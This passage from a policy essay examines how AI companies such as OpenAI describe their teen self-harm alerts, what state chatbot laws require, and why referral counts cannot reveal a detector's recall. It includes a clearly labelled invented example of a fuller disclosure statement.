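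Investors also sued Evolv over the advertising. Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* reports that in April 2026 they asked a court to approve a $15 million settlement of allegations that Evolv had overstated the scanner's effectiveness and improperly recorded revenue.

### Four kinds of statement

Companies describe their guardrails in sentences that sound alike but need different evidence. The OpenAI sentence in the table comes from *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025), and Truth in Advertising quotes the others from Evolv's website.

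| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the rule | "If we detect certain serious safety concerns, we will notify you." (OpenAI) | Records showing that every detected concern led to a notice |
| Claim about the detector | "it can detect all the weapons" (Evolv, describing its earlier claim) | Recall on a stated set of weapons at a stated sensitivity |
| Claim about outcomes | "keep visitors safe from concealed weapons and intruders" (Evolv) | The end-to-end catch rate, and what happened to visitors |
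| General disclaimer | "No technology that exists in the world is 100% foolproof." (Evolv) | None, because it is true of every product |

A parent can easily read OpenAI's promise about the rule as a claim about outcomes:

1. If OpenAI detects a serious concern, it will notify me.
2. If my child is in serious danger, OpenAI will notify me.
3. OpenAI hasn't notified me, so my child isn't in serious danger.

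OpenAI promises only the first of these. The second leaves out the detector, and the third follows from the second. A parent who hears nothing can conclude only that OpenAI has not detected a concern it considers serious enough, or has not yet acted on one. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI writes more cautiously that parents "may be notified".

How much silence should reassure a parent depends on the end-to-end catch rate. If *p* is the chance of a crisis before the parent considers the silence, *c* is the catch rate and false alerts are rare, then

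chance of a crisis after silence = p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 30% chance that their child is in crisis, and the system sends no alert. If the system catches 95% of crises, the parent should lower that estimate to 2%. If it catches 60%, the estimate should fall to 15%, and if it catches 10%, only to 28%. Without a catch rate, the parent can't tell which of these applies.

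When OpenAI announced its parental alerts, it said "No system is perfect" and admitted that it might "raise an alarm when there isn't real danger", but argued that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. This presents silence as something OpenAI would choose in a doubtful case, and doesn't mention that OpenAI may be silent because its software detected nothing. The same announcement calls guardrails "not foolproof", but the failure it describes is someone deliberately getting around them, which doesn't cover a teenager who hints at self-harm in words the detector doesn't recognise.

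### What chatbot laws ask for

Lawmakers have begun to require guardrails for people who tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The law does not require a person to read the conversation.

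From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of referrals they made. The office will post the data online. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law sets no minimum recall and doesn't require operators to submit test results. The report may contain only the listed items, so a company that knew its recall would have to publish it elsewhere.

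An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by an independent third party and a count of the conversations in which the operator detected suicidal thoughts, according to a California Legislature analysis. In a later California Legislature analysis, the only remaining count is of referrals. CalMatters (2025) reports that child-safety advocates who had supported the bill turned against it after the changes, saying lawmakers had conceded too much to the technology industry. The count of detections wouldn't have revealed recall either, but an auditor could have looked for missed cases.

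A similar law in New York took effect on 5 November 2025, shortly before California's, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). By September 2026 twelve states had passed such laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027.

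The laws differ in how good the detector has to be. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that Oregon requires "evidence-based methods" for detection and further intervention if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington requires only "reasonable methods", but also covers eating disorders. Both states, like California, make operators disclose how many referrals they issue.

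Colorado may come closest to evaluating whether safeguards work. Under rules its attorney general proposed in August 2026, the state would consider how effective a company's safeguards are and how well the company tests them. But as Tobey and colleagues describe them, these factors apply to rules against sexual content and emotional dependence, not to the detection of suicidal users.

### Why a count of referrals cannot show recall

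A referral count includes correct referrals and false alarms, and leaves out everyone who needed a referral and didn't get one. Suppose that three services each report 10,000 referrals in a year, with no more than one per person:

| Service | Referrals | People at risk who got one | People at risk who got none | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| B | 10,000 | 9,000 | 81,000 | 10% |
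| C | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The state's website would show the same number for all three. A change from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret, because referrals can rise when the detector improves, when more people use the service, or when the chatbot starts giving out the hotline number unnecessarily. In Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT offered some crisis resources that weren't needed, and a raw count of referrals could include those.

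Two more numbers would make an estimate possible: the share of referrals that went to people at risk, and the elusion rate among conversations without a referral. Suicidal thoughts, unlike plans for violence, are common enough to make measuring the elusion rate practical. Suicidal thoughts or self-harm came up in 1% of randomly sampled conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash. A general chatbot would need a larger sample, and its operator would have to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it read.

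### A legal duty to alert parents

California added a second law in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law requires an operator to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and that an operator that fails to act may be liable. OpenAI supported the law.

If such a duty begins when the chatbot *detects* a threat, a company with a poor detector has fewer duties than a company with a good one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses a June version of the bill, which preceded the final text. That version required a notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account "shows a substantial risk" of harm. An account can show a risk that the software missed, so under that wording a miss could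 itself be a breach.

The June version also required annual independent audits, with confidential reports sent to the state's attorney general. Approved researchers could study anonymised data from the reports. An auditor with access to unflagged conversations could measure recall, which parents and outside testers can't do, but parents would learn the result only if someone published it.

Ordinary consumer-protection law applies even where no chatbot law does. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is not an accusation, but the Evolv order shows how the agency approaches such cases, because it covers claims that a company makes "expressly or by implication". If most parents take "we will notify you" to mean they will hear about any serious danger, a company could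 mislead them with a literally true sentence.

### A full statement

OpenAI's sentence, "If we detect certain serious safety concerns, we will notify you", could be the starting point for a statement that parents can use. This version is for an imaginary company, and all its figures are invented:

> Our alerts cover typed conversations on teenagers' accounts that a parent linked at least three hours earlier. About 40% of the teenagers who use our service have such an account. The alerts do not cover voice conversations. In October 2026 we tested the alerts on 400 conversations written by clinicians, each sent from a different account. Two psychiatrists had agreed that every conversation showed a risk of suicide or self-harm serious enough to tell a parent. Our software flagged 292 of the 400, or 73% (95% confidence interval: 68% to 77%). It flagged 90% of the 200 conversations that stated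 the danger openly (85% to 94%) and 56% of the 200 that only hinted at it (49% to 63%). It flagged 80% of the 300 in English (75% to 84%) and 52% of the 100 in Spanish (42% to 62%). Our staff opened nine in ten of the flagged conversations within an hour, and the longest wait was nine hours. They sent parents alerts for 248 of the 400 test conversations, or 62% (57% to 67%). We ran this test once and have not changed the software since. We have never measured how many real crises we miss, or tested the alerts in other languages. Your child may be in danger even if you receive no alert.

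The settings page needs only two sentences of this: "In our test, parents got no alert about roughly four in ten teenagers at serious risk. Please keep checking on your child yourself." The longer text is for journalists, regulators and parents who want to know more.

After accounting for coverage, an alert would reach the parents of only about 25% (0.40 × 0.62) of the service's teenagers in crisis, assuming that teenagers with linked accounts are as likely to be in crisis as the others and that the test resembles real conversations. A company that published only "73% recall" would mislead parents about the service, even though the figure is accurate for the detector.

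### Objections to publishing recall

Evolv has given a security reason for disclosing less, describing a "very delicate balance" between informing the public and "keeping information out of the hands of bad actors". The reason has some merit. A scanner that finds 58% of knives may deter more pupils if they believe it finds them all, and a list of the knife models it misses would help an attacker. For Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, even publishing recall by subject could show an attacker which subjects to try first.

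But the need to withhold details doesn't justify advertising a scanner that detects every weapon. A company can publish an overall figure and give the breakdown to buyers, auditors or regulators in confidence, as the court in the *Broiler Chicken* case had the parties share samples of missed documents with each other. The objection is also much weaker for suicide alerts, because most of the people the detector misses are not trying to defeat it. Some teenagers want to hide a crisis from their parents and might learn from the statement above to hint instead of speaking openly, though many of them probably do that already.

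Company lawyers are most likely to object to publishing a miss rate because of liability. A published rate is a written admission that the company knew its detector failed, and the family of someone the detector missed could use it in court. California's 2025 law lets people injured by violations claim at least $1,000 per violation. Evolv, however, got into legal trouble for allegedly claiming too much, and the FTC's order allows it to publish a rate it can support.

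A company that never measures recall has no bad figure for anyone to use against it, so voluntary disclosure penalises the companies that do measure it. OpenAI faced a version of this problem when it published a model card for its abuse-image classifier and its competitors published nothing. Lawmakers could remove the advantage of not measuring by requiring every operator to run the same kind of test. They could also specify that a published figure is not by itself proof of negligence, while leaving companies liable for ignoring what they found.

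A low figure might also discourage people from using a safeguard that does some good. A parent who reads that the alerts miss four in ten crises may not link the accounts, and would then get no alerts at all. Publishing the figure with an explanation that six warnings in ten are far better than none, and that linking the accounts takes a few minutes, would address this better than withholding it, because parents who overestimate the alerts may watch their children less closely. OpenAI itself argues that alarming a parent unnecessarily is better than staying silent about a possible danger. The same argument supports telling parents that a detector misses many crises, since they can act on that information.
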